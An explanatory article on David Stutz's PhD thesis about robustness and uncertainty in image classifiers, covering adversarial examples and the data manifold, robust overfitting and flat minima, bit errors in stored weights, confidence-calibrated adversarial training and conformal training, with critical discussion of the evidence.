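# David Stutz's PhD thesis on robustness and uncertainty estimation in deep learning

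## What the thesis covers and what it argues

David Stutz's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022), is about image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Stutz studies how well these networks perform when their inputs or stored parameters are disturbed, and how they can indicate that a prediction is unreliable.

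Stutz did most of the work at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken and defended the thesis at Saarland University on 22 July 2022. Bernt Schiele was the main supervisor and Matthias Hein the second. Both reviewed the thesis, as did M. Pawan Kumar and Mario Fritz. The last study, on classifiers that predict sets of classes, came out of an internship at the AI company DeepMind.

The thesis won the 2023 DAGM MVTec Dissertation Award from DAGM, the German Association for Pattern Recognition. The award honours an outstanding dissertation from the preceding year in pattern recognition, image processing, machine vision or machine learning, and comes with 2,500 euros donated by the company MVTec Software. DAGM's award page gives reasons for many of its other choices but only the title for Stutz's thesis, so it is unclear which of the studies in it mattered most to the jury. A workshop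 at the 2021 CVPR conference had already recognised one of them, the work on memory errors, as a distinguished paper.

### One classifier and two ways to disturb it

Most of what follows involves a classifier f(x; w), which outputs a score for each class. Here x is the image, a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and w is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone can disturb either one by changing the image to x + δ or the weights to w + ν.

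Stutz draws this for a toy problem with two classes, where each example is a point on a plane and the classifier's decision boundary is a curve between them. Adding δ moves a point across the model's boundary but not across the true one, so the correct label stays the same and the model misclassifies the point. Adding ν moves the model's boundary and leaves the points where they were. Either disturbance can be random, like sensor noise or a faulty memory cell, or an adversary can choose it to do as much damage as possible.

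The classifier's output can indicate uncertainty in two ways. Usually the output is one class with a probability, called the confidence, and a low confidence indicates uncertainty. The classifier can instead return a set of classes, such as {cat, dog, truck}, with a larger set indicating more uncertainty.

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong because somebody has changed it slightly, on purpose. The word "slightly" needs a definition, since an attacker with no limits could simply swap in a different picture. The threat model supplies it, by fixing the set of changes the attacker may make. In most of the thesis the threat model is a bound on the size of δ under an Lp norm:

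‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The choice of p determines how the size of a change is measured. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of values that change. Stutz works mainly with L∞. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a typical limit is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. The limit is a rough proxy for the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing. A sticker in one corner or a slight rotation also leaves the content intact, but either can far exceed a small L∞ limit, so such attacks need their own threat models.

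Nobody can in general compute the worst permitted δ for a neural network exactly, so attackers approximate it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random δ within the limit. It computes how the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, depends on each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves δ back to the nearest point inside, and then repeats the process. In the earliest of the robustness studies, Stutz ran 40 steps from each of five random starts. PGD is a white-box attack because it needs access to the model's gradients. Black-box attacks need less access and can, for instance, send the model many queries and observe its outputs.

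Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the δ that raises the loss L the most for an image x with true label y. In the outer problem, the defender chooses the weights w that keep this worst-case loss low on average (denoted by E). In practice, training alternates between the two. For each small batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The label y stays the same, so the network has to assign each altered image its original label with high confidence. A common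 variant attacks only half of each batch, which usually preserves more accuracy on clean images but reduces robustness somewhat.

Robust test error is the share of test examples that the model misclassifies when an attacker may alter each one within the threat model. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 unaltered test images, and an attack fools it on another 400. Its ordinary test error is 5% and its robust test error is 45%, which includes the 50 images it got wrong without an attack. In the chapter on the data manifold, Stutz instead reports the attack's success rate among images that the model originally classified correctly. In this example, that would be 400 out of 950, or about 42%.

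Either way, the measured figure is only a lower bound. When an attack fails, a harmful δ may still exist, and a better attack may find it. Researchers have broken a large share of the proposed defences in this way, using adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence.

### The component papers

Each chapter on robustness or uncertainty grew out of a conference paper, and the one on memory errors also has a longer journal version.

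| Chapter | Paper | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* | CVPR 2019 | Where adversarial examples lie in relation to natural images |
| 5 | *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* | ICCV 2021 | Why robustness gained in training carries over poorly to new images |
| 6 | *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* | MLSys 2021 | Random bit flips in the memory that holds the weights |
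| 6 | *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* | IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence, 2023 | Extended version, with deliberate bit flips |
| 7 | *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* | ICML 2020 | Low confidence on adversarial examples |
| 8 | *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* | ICLR 2022 | Training a model to predict sets of classes |

Stutz is the first author of all six papers and ran the experiments. Hein and Schiele co-wrote everything up to chapter 7, and Hein also contributed a proposition and its proof to that chapter. Nandhini Chandramoorthy joined them for the two papers on bit errors, a collaboration with IBM Research. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Ali Taylan Cemgil and Arnaud Doucet, who supervised the DeepMind internship, co-wrote the last paper. The journal article was still under review when Stutz finished the thesis, and the publication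 list on the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *David Stutz (PhD Student)* page shows where and when it was published. The thesis gives both 2021 and 2022 as the year of the conformal paper, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists 2022.

The chapters do not follow the order in which the papers came out. A first version of the confidence work was online in 2019, the same year as the manifold paper, and the study of flat minima appeared two years later. So the idea of training a network to be uncertain came soon after the finding about manifolds and did not draw on the later work on flatness.

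Another chapter, from early in the doctorate, turns from these topics to completing the 3D shapes of objects such as cars from the sparse, noisy points that a laser scanner records. Stutz and Andreas Geiger trained a network to do this without the complete true shapes of the scanned objects. The network first learned from synthetic models what such objects look like, then learned to fit shapes of that kind to the scans.

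### The argument that joins robustness and uncertainty

Stutz presents the studies as contributions to one practical aim, the safe use of deep learning where mistakes have serious consequences. He does not connect them in a single argument, so the five steps below reconstruct one from the thesis's abstract, its introduction and the openings of its later chapters.

1. Accuracy on a test set is not enough for high-stakes use. Deep learning has moved into driving and medical diagnosis, where a wrong decision can cost lives. A fixed test set shows how often a model is right on images much like those it learned from. It does not show what happens when somebody puts a sticker on a street sign, when the patients come from a different population, or when the hardware corrupts the model.

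2. Adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Of all possible arrangements of pixels, only a tiny fraction look like real digits or faces, and the assumption is that these lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Earlier researchers had put adversarial examples down to rare pockets in the classifier's decision surface, or to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Stutz's experiments support a different account, in which the usual attack pushes an image off the surface, nearly at a right angle.

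3. Away from the manifold a model should signal doubt. Training has given it no natural images there from which to learn a label. Stutz draws this inference at the start of chapter 7: since adversarial examples probably leave the manifold, "encourage the model to reflect this by reducing the predicted confidence". The method that results, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), lets the user reject whatever the model is unsure about.

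4. Doubt extends to unseen attacks better than confident labels do. A network that has trained against L∞ changes up to some ε often fails just beyond that ε, or against an L2 attack. Stutz's hypothesis is that the demand for high confidence is to blame. Follow a straight line from an image of a 2 to an image of a 7, and somewhere in between neither label makes sense any more, so there is no sensible way to carry on a confident prediction. An even spread of probability over all classes makes sense anywhere along the way.

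5. Measured robustness guarantees nothing, so safe use needs a statistical guarantee. A low robust test error records which attacks have failed so far. Conformal prediction, a calibration method that returns sets of classes, can promise that the set contains the true class with a probability the user picks. Conformal training, the subject of chapter 8, prepares the network for that calibration.

Experiments can test whether adversarial examples leave the manifold and whether low confidence carries over to new attacks. The claim that a model should be unsure about an adversarial example is a judgement about what we want from the model, and a reasonable person could reject it. If the change to a photograph of a cat is too small to see, people still see a cat, so "cat" is the right answer even if the image is off the manifold. Standard adversarial training teaches the model to give that answer.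 The geometry alone does not settle which response is better, and Stutz's case for low confidence relies heavily on its practical advantage against attacks not used in training. Stutz also constructed adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, or on a learned approximation of it, and the argument that a model should be unsure because the input is off the manifold does not apply to these.

The work on conformal prediction is the part least connected to the rest of the thesis. Stutz introduces it as "taking a step back from adversarial robustness". Its guarantee about the true class holds when the examples used for calibration come from the same distribution as those the model sees later. An attacker who alters the later images breaks that condition. The guarantee therefore addresses the concern that good test results guarantee nothing, but only for ordinary images. Stutz lists conformal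 prediction under attack among the directions for future work.

The conclusion of the thesis describes the parts more modestly, as "three complementary research directions": understanding adversarial examples and adversarial training, robustness to bit errors in the weights, and improving robustness together with uncertainty estimation. "Complementary" is a fair word, because the work on changed weights is not a step in the chain above. A bit flip in memory leaves the image unchanged, so there is no departure from the manifold for the model to detect. The remedy also differs. Stutz trains the network to keep giving the right answer despite the damage, rather than to become unsure. The motive is partly economic, since running chips at a lower voltage saves energy but causes more memory errors.

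The weight studies share a method with the rest of the thesis. Training on bit errors, like adversarial training, injects the disturbance during training so that the network learns to withstand it. The study of flat minima combines weight and image disturbances. Stutz shifts the weights by ν, attacks the images with δ, and records how much the loss rises.

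## Robustness to changed inputs and changed weights

### Measuring the distance to the manifold

Checking whether an adversarial example has left the data manifold requires knowing the manifold, which is unknown for photographs. Stutz therefore built FONTS, a synthetic dataset of the letters A to J in about 1,000 typefaces. A program generates each image from a letter, a typeface and six numbers that set the letter's position, slant, size and rotation. The manifold is the set of images this program can produce.

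Stutz also used three real datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the classifier had to label male or female). For these, a neural network has to learn an approximation of the manifold, and Stutz used a VAE-GAN, a generative model with three parts. An encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, the latent code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. A discriminator is trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones, and its feedback trains the decoder to produce more realistic images. After training, a small change to z gives another plausible image, so the decoder's outputs form an approximate manifold. Stutz trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that the decoder for 5s would produce only 5s.

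On FONTS, Stutz took each adversarial example x̃ and searched for the nearest image that the program could produce with the same letter and font. Calling that image π(x̃), the distance to the manifold is

‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz approximated the manifold more crudely, using the flat surface through the original image's 50 nearest neighbours. He attacked 1,000 test images with ordinary PGD under an L∞ limit of 0.3.

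On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the size of the change, ‖δ‖₂. This happens when an attack leaves the manifold nearly at a right angle. The two real datasets showed the same pattern. Hein's theoretical explanation is that a well-trained classifier has a low, almost constant loss on the manifold near an image, so the gradient has almost no component along it. An attack that follows the gradient therefore moves almost straight off the manifold.

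Ordinary attacks change an image in a direction almost perpendicular to the manifold, so they do not work by turning or stretching the letter. However, this does not show that adversarial changes differ from random noise in this respect. A FONTS image has 784 pixels, and with the letter and font fixed the manifold has only six directions. A randomly chosen change would have less than 1% of its squared length along those six, so it would also be almost perpendicular to the manifold.

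### Attacks that stay on the manifold

An attack can also stay on the manifold if it changes the latent code and leaves the pixels to the decoder. Stutz encoded each image as z and looked for the small change ζ that most raised the classifier's loss:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with η = 0.3

This produced adversarial examples on all four datasets, though they were harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes make visual sense, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. They can also be large in pixel terms, and in one example a latent change of at most 0.16 altered a pixel by 99% of the brightness range.

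Stutz then trained five classifiers for each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As more data lowered the test error, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The link was strong on FONTS and MNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz concludes that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization". That is partly true by definition, since an on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible image of its class that the classifier gets wrong. The attack finds such mistakes faster than random sampling would.

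Training on these examples lowered the test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on MNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs matched the data less well. It returned when Stutz replaced the learned manifold with adversarially chosen rotations, shifts and similar transformations. When a single VAE-GAN covered all the classes, the attack turned some images into members of another class, and training on the attacked images gave slightly worse results than normal training.

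The results depend on how well a model has learned the manifold, except on FONTS, where the manifold is known exactly. On CelebA, many of the on-manifold examples looked unrealistic. Stutz names the need to approximate the manifold as the main obstacle to using the method at a larger scale.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) later estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of the class by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every dimension of image space passes close to every image, which would explain why a tiny step off the manifold is enough to reach the wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions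 were more robust. These results fit Stutz's finding, though the right angle he found cannot itself explain why the step can be so short.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and some researchers had argued that no method can avoid this. Tsipras and colleagues proved this claim for a toy dataset. In the two-feature version that Stutz discusses, the label is +1 or −1 and the first feature matches it with probability p. The second feature is a random number centred on η times the label. An attacker who may shift the second feature by 2η can make one class look like the other, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

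Stutz objects that this attacker changes the correct answer. Suppose p is 0.9, η is 3, and an example of class +1 has a first feature of −1 and a second of 3. If the attacker moves the second feature to −3, Bayes' rule favours the label −1 by about 590 million to one, so −1 is a sensible answer. The objection depends on Stutz's definition, under which an adversarial example must keep its most probable label. Stutz accepts that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

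The experiments support the narrower claim that, for a network of fixed design, more training data lowers the test error without making ordinary attacks more successful. On this account, adversarial training reduces accuracy because the network has to learn noise-like patterns off the manifold as well as the task, which takes more examples. On FONTS, adversarial training matched the accuracy of normal training once it had 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

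Researchers have since tried far larger increases in training data on CIFAR10. They usually report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust test error. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of strong attacks, lists a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled images at 59.53% for ε = 8/255. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports tests with up to 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR10's training set. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with the paper's method reached 93.17% accuracy on clean images and 67.86% under attack.

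*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained ones. The most robust CIFAR10 model, from a list that ends in 2024, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 96.0% clean accuracy, so the network trained with synthetic images is about 2.8 points less accurate on clean images. Among models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the average drop in clean accuracy was 7.9 points on CIFAR10 and 14 points on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes.

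More data has reduced the accuracy lost to robust training, as Stutz's account predicts, but it has not eliminated the loss on photographs, where the doubling that was enough for FONTS falls far short. The 2.8-point figure understates the loss, because the ordinary network was trained without synthetic images. These results do not show whether more data would close the remaining gap.

Part of the shortfall in robust accuracy may come from the test itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier work in which CIFAR10 robustness grew with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fooled people. By Stutz's definition, an image whose true class has changed is no longer an adversarial example, and a classifier should not be penalised for it.

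### Robust overfitting and flat minima

The need for more data also shows up during training as robust overfitting, in which a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting them on new ones. Stutz trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. Robustness on test images began to fall soon after epoch 60. By the end, the robust error was 62.8% on test images and 10.7% on training images. Stopping at the best point would have given a robust test error of 54.6%.

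Stutz looked for an explanation in the shape of the loss. Training searches for weights with a low loss, which may lie in a wide, flat valley or a narrow, sharp one. The valleys for new images are slightly shifted from those for training images. The sharper the valley, the more this shift can raise the loss at the trained weights.

Stutz has two measures of flatness, both based on how much the loss on attacked images rises when the weights shift by ν. The average-case measure uses random shifts:

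E over ν of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w + ν), y) ] − max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y)

The worst-case measure looks for the most damaging shift:

max over ν of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w + ν), y) ] − max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y)

In both, a lower number means a flatter minimum. The shift in each layer l of the network may be at most a fraction ξ of the size of that layer's weights:

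‖ν⁽ˡ⁾‖₂ ≤ ξ ‖w⁽ˡ⁾‖₂

Random shifts can be as large as half the weights (ξ = 0.5), whereas the worst-case measure uses ξ = 0.00075 because the loss rises steeply in the worst directions. Setting the limit relative to the size of the weights solves an old problem with flatness measures. In many networks, doubling certain weights leaves every prediction unchanged because a later step rescales the result. The network stays exactly as robust and the relative measures do not change, but when Stutz did this, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, fell from 1,990 to 505.

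Stutz applied them to adversarial training and many of its variants. Average-case flatness correlated strongly with the loss on attacked test images, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.85. For worst-case flatness the coefficient was 0.54. When Stutz measured average-case flatness on clean images instead of attacked ones, it was only 0.27. A selection of the results:

| Training method | Robust test error | Robust training error | Average-case flatness | Robust test error with early stopping |
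|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 54.6% |
| Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks flat regions | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 56.9% |
| AT-AWP, which also trains on harmful weight shifts | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| AutoAugment, which varies the training images | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 53.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 48.9% |

In the abstract, Stutz writes that robust overfitting "is caused by converging to particularly sharp minima". The evidence does not establish this. Flatness and robustness worsen together during training, which is equally compatible with overfitting causing the sharpness, and at one point in the chapter Stutz writes that "robust overfitting causes sharper minima".

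Methods designed to find flat minima improve robustness, which is better evidence than a correlation. But these methods also change other things. Entropy-SGD, for example, has a robust training error of 46.1%, so it may overfit less simply because it fits the training images less closely. It also finds the flattest minimum in the table but is not the most robust method.

The early-stopping results also suggest that flatness tracks how far a network has overfitted more than how robust it could have become. Stutz sorts the methods into three groups by their final robust test error, which averages 54.3% in the best group and 61.0% in the worst. If each run stops at its best epoch, the averages are 53.6% and 54.4%.

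Stutz is more cautious in his concluding chapter than in the abstract. He concedes that optimising for flatness does not fully remove robust overfitting, that early stopping is still indispensable, and that good robust generalization may also need other factors. Andriushchenko, Hein and colleagues later reported in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that scale-invariant sharpness measures did not predict ordinary generalization well in modern settings and often reflected training choices such as the learning rate instead. The study did not test adversarial training, so Stutz's correlation stands, but its results make a general causal role for sharpness less likely.

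### Bit errors in stored weights

The flatness study shifts weights only to measure flatness, but in hardware the weights can really change. Accelerators, which are chips built to run neural networks, keep the weights in on-chip memory, and reading that memory uses much of the chip's energy. Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy because the energy per access falls with the square of the voltage. Below a certain voltage, however, some memory cells start to return a 0 for a 1 or the reverse, and the share of failing cells grows exponentially as the voltage drops. If a network can tolerate errors in 1% of its bits, lowering the voltage can save roughly 30% of the memory's energy. Common error-correcting codes do not help much at that error rate, because they can repair only one error per word and 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more.

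The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the chip stores the weight. Quantization turns each weight into a whole number of, say, 8 bits, by dividing it by a step size Δ. If the weights lie between −q and q and each takes m bits, then

Δ = q / (2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

An error in the lowest bit changes the weight by Δ, while an error in the highest bit changes it by about q. Stutz's robust quantization fits a separate range to each layer, so that q is no larger than it has to be. It stores the values as unsigned integers and rounds to the nearest one instead of cutting off the fraction. These details hardly affect a network without bit errors, but on CIFAR10 with 0.5% of bits flipped, the test error fell from 24.76% under a standard per-layer scheme to 11.28%.

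Weight clipping keeps every weight within a narrow range during training, for instance between −0.1 and 0.1. Training still favors confident predictions, and with small weights the network can produce them only by using many connections, so losing a few does less harm. To check that the robustness comes from this redundancy rather than from the smaller weights themselves, Stutz scaled a clipped network's weights back up to the usual range. Its error with 1% of bits flipped barely changed, from 8.93% to 9.20%.

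At each step, random bit error training computes the loss once with intact weights and once with randomly flipped bits, then uses both results to update the intact weights. The table gives CIFAR10 test errors for 8-bit weights as Stutz added each measure.

| Training | No bit errors | 1% of bits flipped | 1.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
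| With one clipping limit for all layers | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| With a clipping limit for each layer | 4.96% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| With per-layer clipping and random bit error training | 4.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

Stutz estimates an energy saving of about 20% with 8-bit weights if a user accepts at most 0.8 percentage points of extra test error, and about 30% with 4-bit weights and a limit of 2 points. On the much easier MNIST digits, a network with 2-bit weights had an error of only 0.68% when 15% of its bits were flipped.

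The randomness in training is essential. Earlier researchers measured the faulty cells of a particular chip and trained the network on that pattern. When Stutz trained a network this way on one fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits flipped, its error was 7.41% on that pattern but 61.59% on random patterns with the same share of bits flipped. Random training carried over far better to faults measured on two real chips. On the first chip, the error was 7.58% with about 2.75% of bits flipped. The second chip was a harder test because its faults ran along columns of the memory, and the error was 7.34% with about 1.08% of bits flipped.

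Hein also proved a bound for random errors. When the test uses a million random fault patterns and 10,000 images, there is a 99% probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 4.09 percentage points. The bound assumes that faults that occur in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

Stutz applied the measured fault patterns in simulation and did not run the networks on the chips, so the energy figures are estimates. The same memory may also hold the input image and the network's intermediate results, where errors are harder to tolerate. Training against errors in the weights, inputs and intermediate results raised the test error, measured without bit flips, from 4.62% to 9.16%.

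An attacker who can tamper with the memory is a greater threat than random faults, because the attacker can pick the bits that do the most harm. In one test, Stutz let the attacker flip up to 320 of the about 44 million bits in a CIFAR10 network. With robust quantization alone, the network's error rate rose to 91.18%, no better than guessing. Clipping lowered this to 60.76%, random bit error training to 33.86%, and training on deliberately chosen bit errors to 26.22%.

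Training with random bit errors helps surprisingly much here, given that random noise in images generally gives little protection against adversarial examples. One likely reason is that training flips about 880,000 bits at a time. But with 640 chosen bit errors, even the network trained on such attacks misclassified 77.43% of the test images.

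## Teaching a model to be unsure about adversarial examples

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduced a method, CCAT, that teaches a network to lower its confidence on attacked images. The user then rejects any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold. Standard adversarial training and training on bit errors instead teach a network to keep giving the right answer despite a disturbance. CCAT is the only part of the thesis that uses an uncertainty estimate as the defence against an attack.

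### Where confident labels stop working

Standard adversarial training teaches a model to assign labels confidently everywhere in the ε-ball, the set of all images within distance ε of a training image. Stutz argues that this makes the model weak against new attacks. It also means that when ε is so large that the ball around an image contains images of another class, the model is trained to give contradictory labels to the same input.

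CCAT changes both the attack used in training and the label that goes with the attacked image. The usual attack lowers the network's confidence in the true class y. CCAT's attack looks for the change δ that gives some wrong class k as much confidence as possible:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of fₖ(x + δ; w)

Here fₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. A wrong prediction does little harm if the user rejects it for low confidence, so the attacker needs a confident wrong prediction.

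The label for the attacked image is a mixture of the true label and an even spread over all K classes:

ỹ = λ(δ) · onehot(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · 1/K

The term onehot(y) puts all the probability on the true class. Its weight λ shrinks as the change to the image grows:

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

λ falls from 1 with no change, where the target is the true label, to 0 at the edge of the ball, where the target gives every class equal probability. The exponent ρ sets how quickly λ falls, and Stutz uses 10. With ten classes and a change of a tenth of ε, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The true class gets a target of 0.35 + 0.65/10, or about 0.41, and each other class gets about 0.065. At half of ε, λ is about 0.001.

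The network therefore learns to be unsure in most of the ball. Stutz expected it to stay unsure outside the ball, because nothing in the training would make it confident again there. The network learns the actual task from clean images, which make up half of each batch.

Stutz checked this on MNIST by following the path from a 2 to a 7. The CCAT network soon became almost completely unsure and regained its confidence only near the 7, while a network with standard adversarial training stayed confident throughout.

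### Rejecting images and scoring the result

Stutz sets the confidence threshold τ so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass it. He chooses it using 1,000 held-out clean images and no adversarial examples. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this gave CCAT a threshold of about 0.6. The other methods in the comparison may reject images by the same rule.

The robust test error then has to account for rejection. Each test image has a clean and an attacked version, and the confidence-thresholded robust error is

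(images with a wrong version that passes τ) / (images with any version that passes τ)

Suppose the model rejects both the clean and the attacked versions of 20 out of 1,000 test images. If a wrong prediction passes the threshold for 392 of the remaining 980, the robust error is 392/980, or 40%. Rejecting an attacked image does not count as an error if the clean version passes and is classified correctly. With τ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary robust test error.

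Defences based on rejection had a poor record by the time Stutz designed his tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that detecting adversarial examples was much harder than researchers had thought. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

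Stutz used seven kinds of attack, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and adapted nearly all of them to look for confident mistakes. His version of PGD uses backtracking, taking a step only if it raises the wrong class's confidence and otherwise shrinking the step size. For each image, he counted only the most confident adversarial example from all the attacks.

This per-image worst case matters a lot for CCAT. On SVHN, its robust error was 23.6% under the best single attack run and 39.1% under all the runs combined. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. A weak evaluation would therefore understate CCAT's robust error much more than that of standard adversarial training.

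### Two points that adversarial training cannot separate

Hein's proposition in this chapter shows how standard adversarial training can lose accuracy unnecessarily. The only possible inputs are x = 0, with label 2, and x = ε, with label 1. Each input always has the same label, so a perfect classifier exists. Suppose the probability p₀ of drawing x = 0 is 0.4.

An attacker with limit ε can move either point onto the other, so adversarial training trains the network to predict both labels at both points. The loss is lowest when the network gives the same output everywhere, with a higher probability for the more common label. It then misclassifies x = 0 every time, so its error is 40%. Mixing in 50% clean examples leads to the same solution.

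CCAT reaches zero error if

λ(ε) < min(p₀/(1 − p₀), (1 − p₀)/p₀)

For p₀ = 0.4 the bound is 2/3, and Stutz's formula satisfies it because λ(ε) is 0. At x = 0, the network is trained on clean examples with weight 0.4 and label 2, and on attacked examples from the other point with weight 0.6 and a target split evenly between the two labels. Label 2 therefore gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 of the probability. At x = ε, label 1 gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The network classifies both points correctly, though without full confidence.

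This fits Stutz's claim that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict. The task allows perfect accuracy, and the loss of accuracy comes from requiring confident labels in a ball that reaches into another class. But the proposition covers only errors on clean inputs. If an attacker moves x = 0 to ε, the result is identical to a natural example of the other class, and no threshold can reject one and accept the other. When ε is too large, CCAT avoids the loss of accuracy but does not become robust at that ε. The proposition also does not address how often real photographs of different classes lie this close together.

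### Results on familiar and new attacks

Stutz trained CCAT only on L∞ attacks, with ε = 0.03 on CIFAR10 and SVHN and 0.3 on MNIST. The table gives CIFAR10 errors in percent, measured after rejection in every row but the first. The adversarial training column shows results for the variant in which half the training images are clean. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack. MSD trains on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. A frame attack may change a three-pixel border in any way. The corruptions include blur, noise and compression.

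| CIFAR10 test | Adversarial training | TRADES | MSD | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no rejection | 16.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 10.1 |
| Clean images | 15.5 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 6.7 |
| L∞ attack, ε = 0.03 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 53.2 | 68.4 |
| L∞ attack, ε = 0.06 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 89.4 | 92.4 |
| L2 attack, ε = 2 | 98.4 | 70.9 | 88.5 | 52.2 |
| L1 attack, ε = 24 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 68.6 | 58.8 |
| L0 attack, ε = 10 | 74.4 | 36.9 | 39.2 | 23.0 |
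| Frame attack | 78.7 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 66.1 |
| Corrupted images | 16.2 | 15.0 | 19.3 | 8.5 |

CCAT is the worst of the four against the attack it was trained on. TRADES does far better, although its network has about ten times as many weights. CCAT also fails against L∞ changes twice as large as those used in training, the most direct test of whether its low confidence extends beyond the training range. CCAT's advantage is against attacks in the other norms, where it beats even MSD, which was trained on smaller L2 and L1 attacks.

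When an attacker can choose the most damaging unseen attack for each CIFAR10 image, CCAT's error is 94.8%, slightly above MSD's 94.1%. Excluding the larger L∞ attack lowers CCAT's error to 77.6%, compared with 93.5% for the best alternative.

CCAT's advantage is clearer on the easier datasets. On SVHN, its robust error was 39.1% under the familiar attack, compared with 56.0% for adversarial training. Under L2 attacks the errors were 29.0% and 99.4%, and under all unseen attacks combined they were 61.1% and 99.9%. On MNIST, CCAT did worse under the familiar attack, with an error of 7.4% compared with 1.7%. But when ε rose from 0.3 to 0.4, CCAT's error reached only 11.9%, while adversarial training failed on every image.

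Stutz also started from random images and tried to make the networks confident about them. On CIFAR10, 75% of these attempts passed the threshold of the adversarially trained network, but none passed CCAT's.

CCAT's clean error of 10.1% is close to the 8.3% of a normally trained network, so CCAT loses much less accuracy than adversarial training does. On corrupted images, its error of 8.5% is lower than the normal network's 12.3%. But that comparison covers only the images each model accepts, so part of the gain may come from rejecting hard ones.

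### Stronger attacks

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches combinations of attack methods, settings and loss functions. On CIFAR10, AutoAttack, a standard set of four fixed attacks, gave CCAT a robust error of 22.4%. A sequence of three attacks found by the program raised this to 60.5%, and a sequence of eight raised it to 73.1%, above the 68.4% that Stutz had measured.

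In the thesis, Stutz replies that this test used a slightly larger ε of 8/255, or about 0.0314, and that his own rerun at 0.03 gave 65.6%. But the notes to Yao and colleagues' results list ε = 0.03 for this model. If the notes are right, the size of the attack does not explain the higher error.

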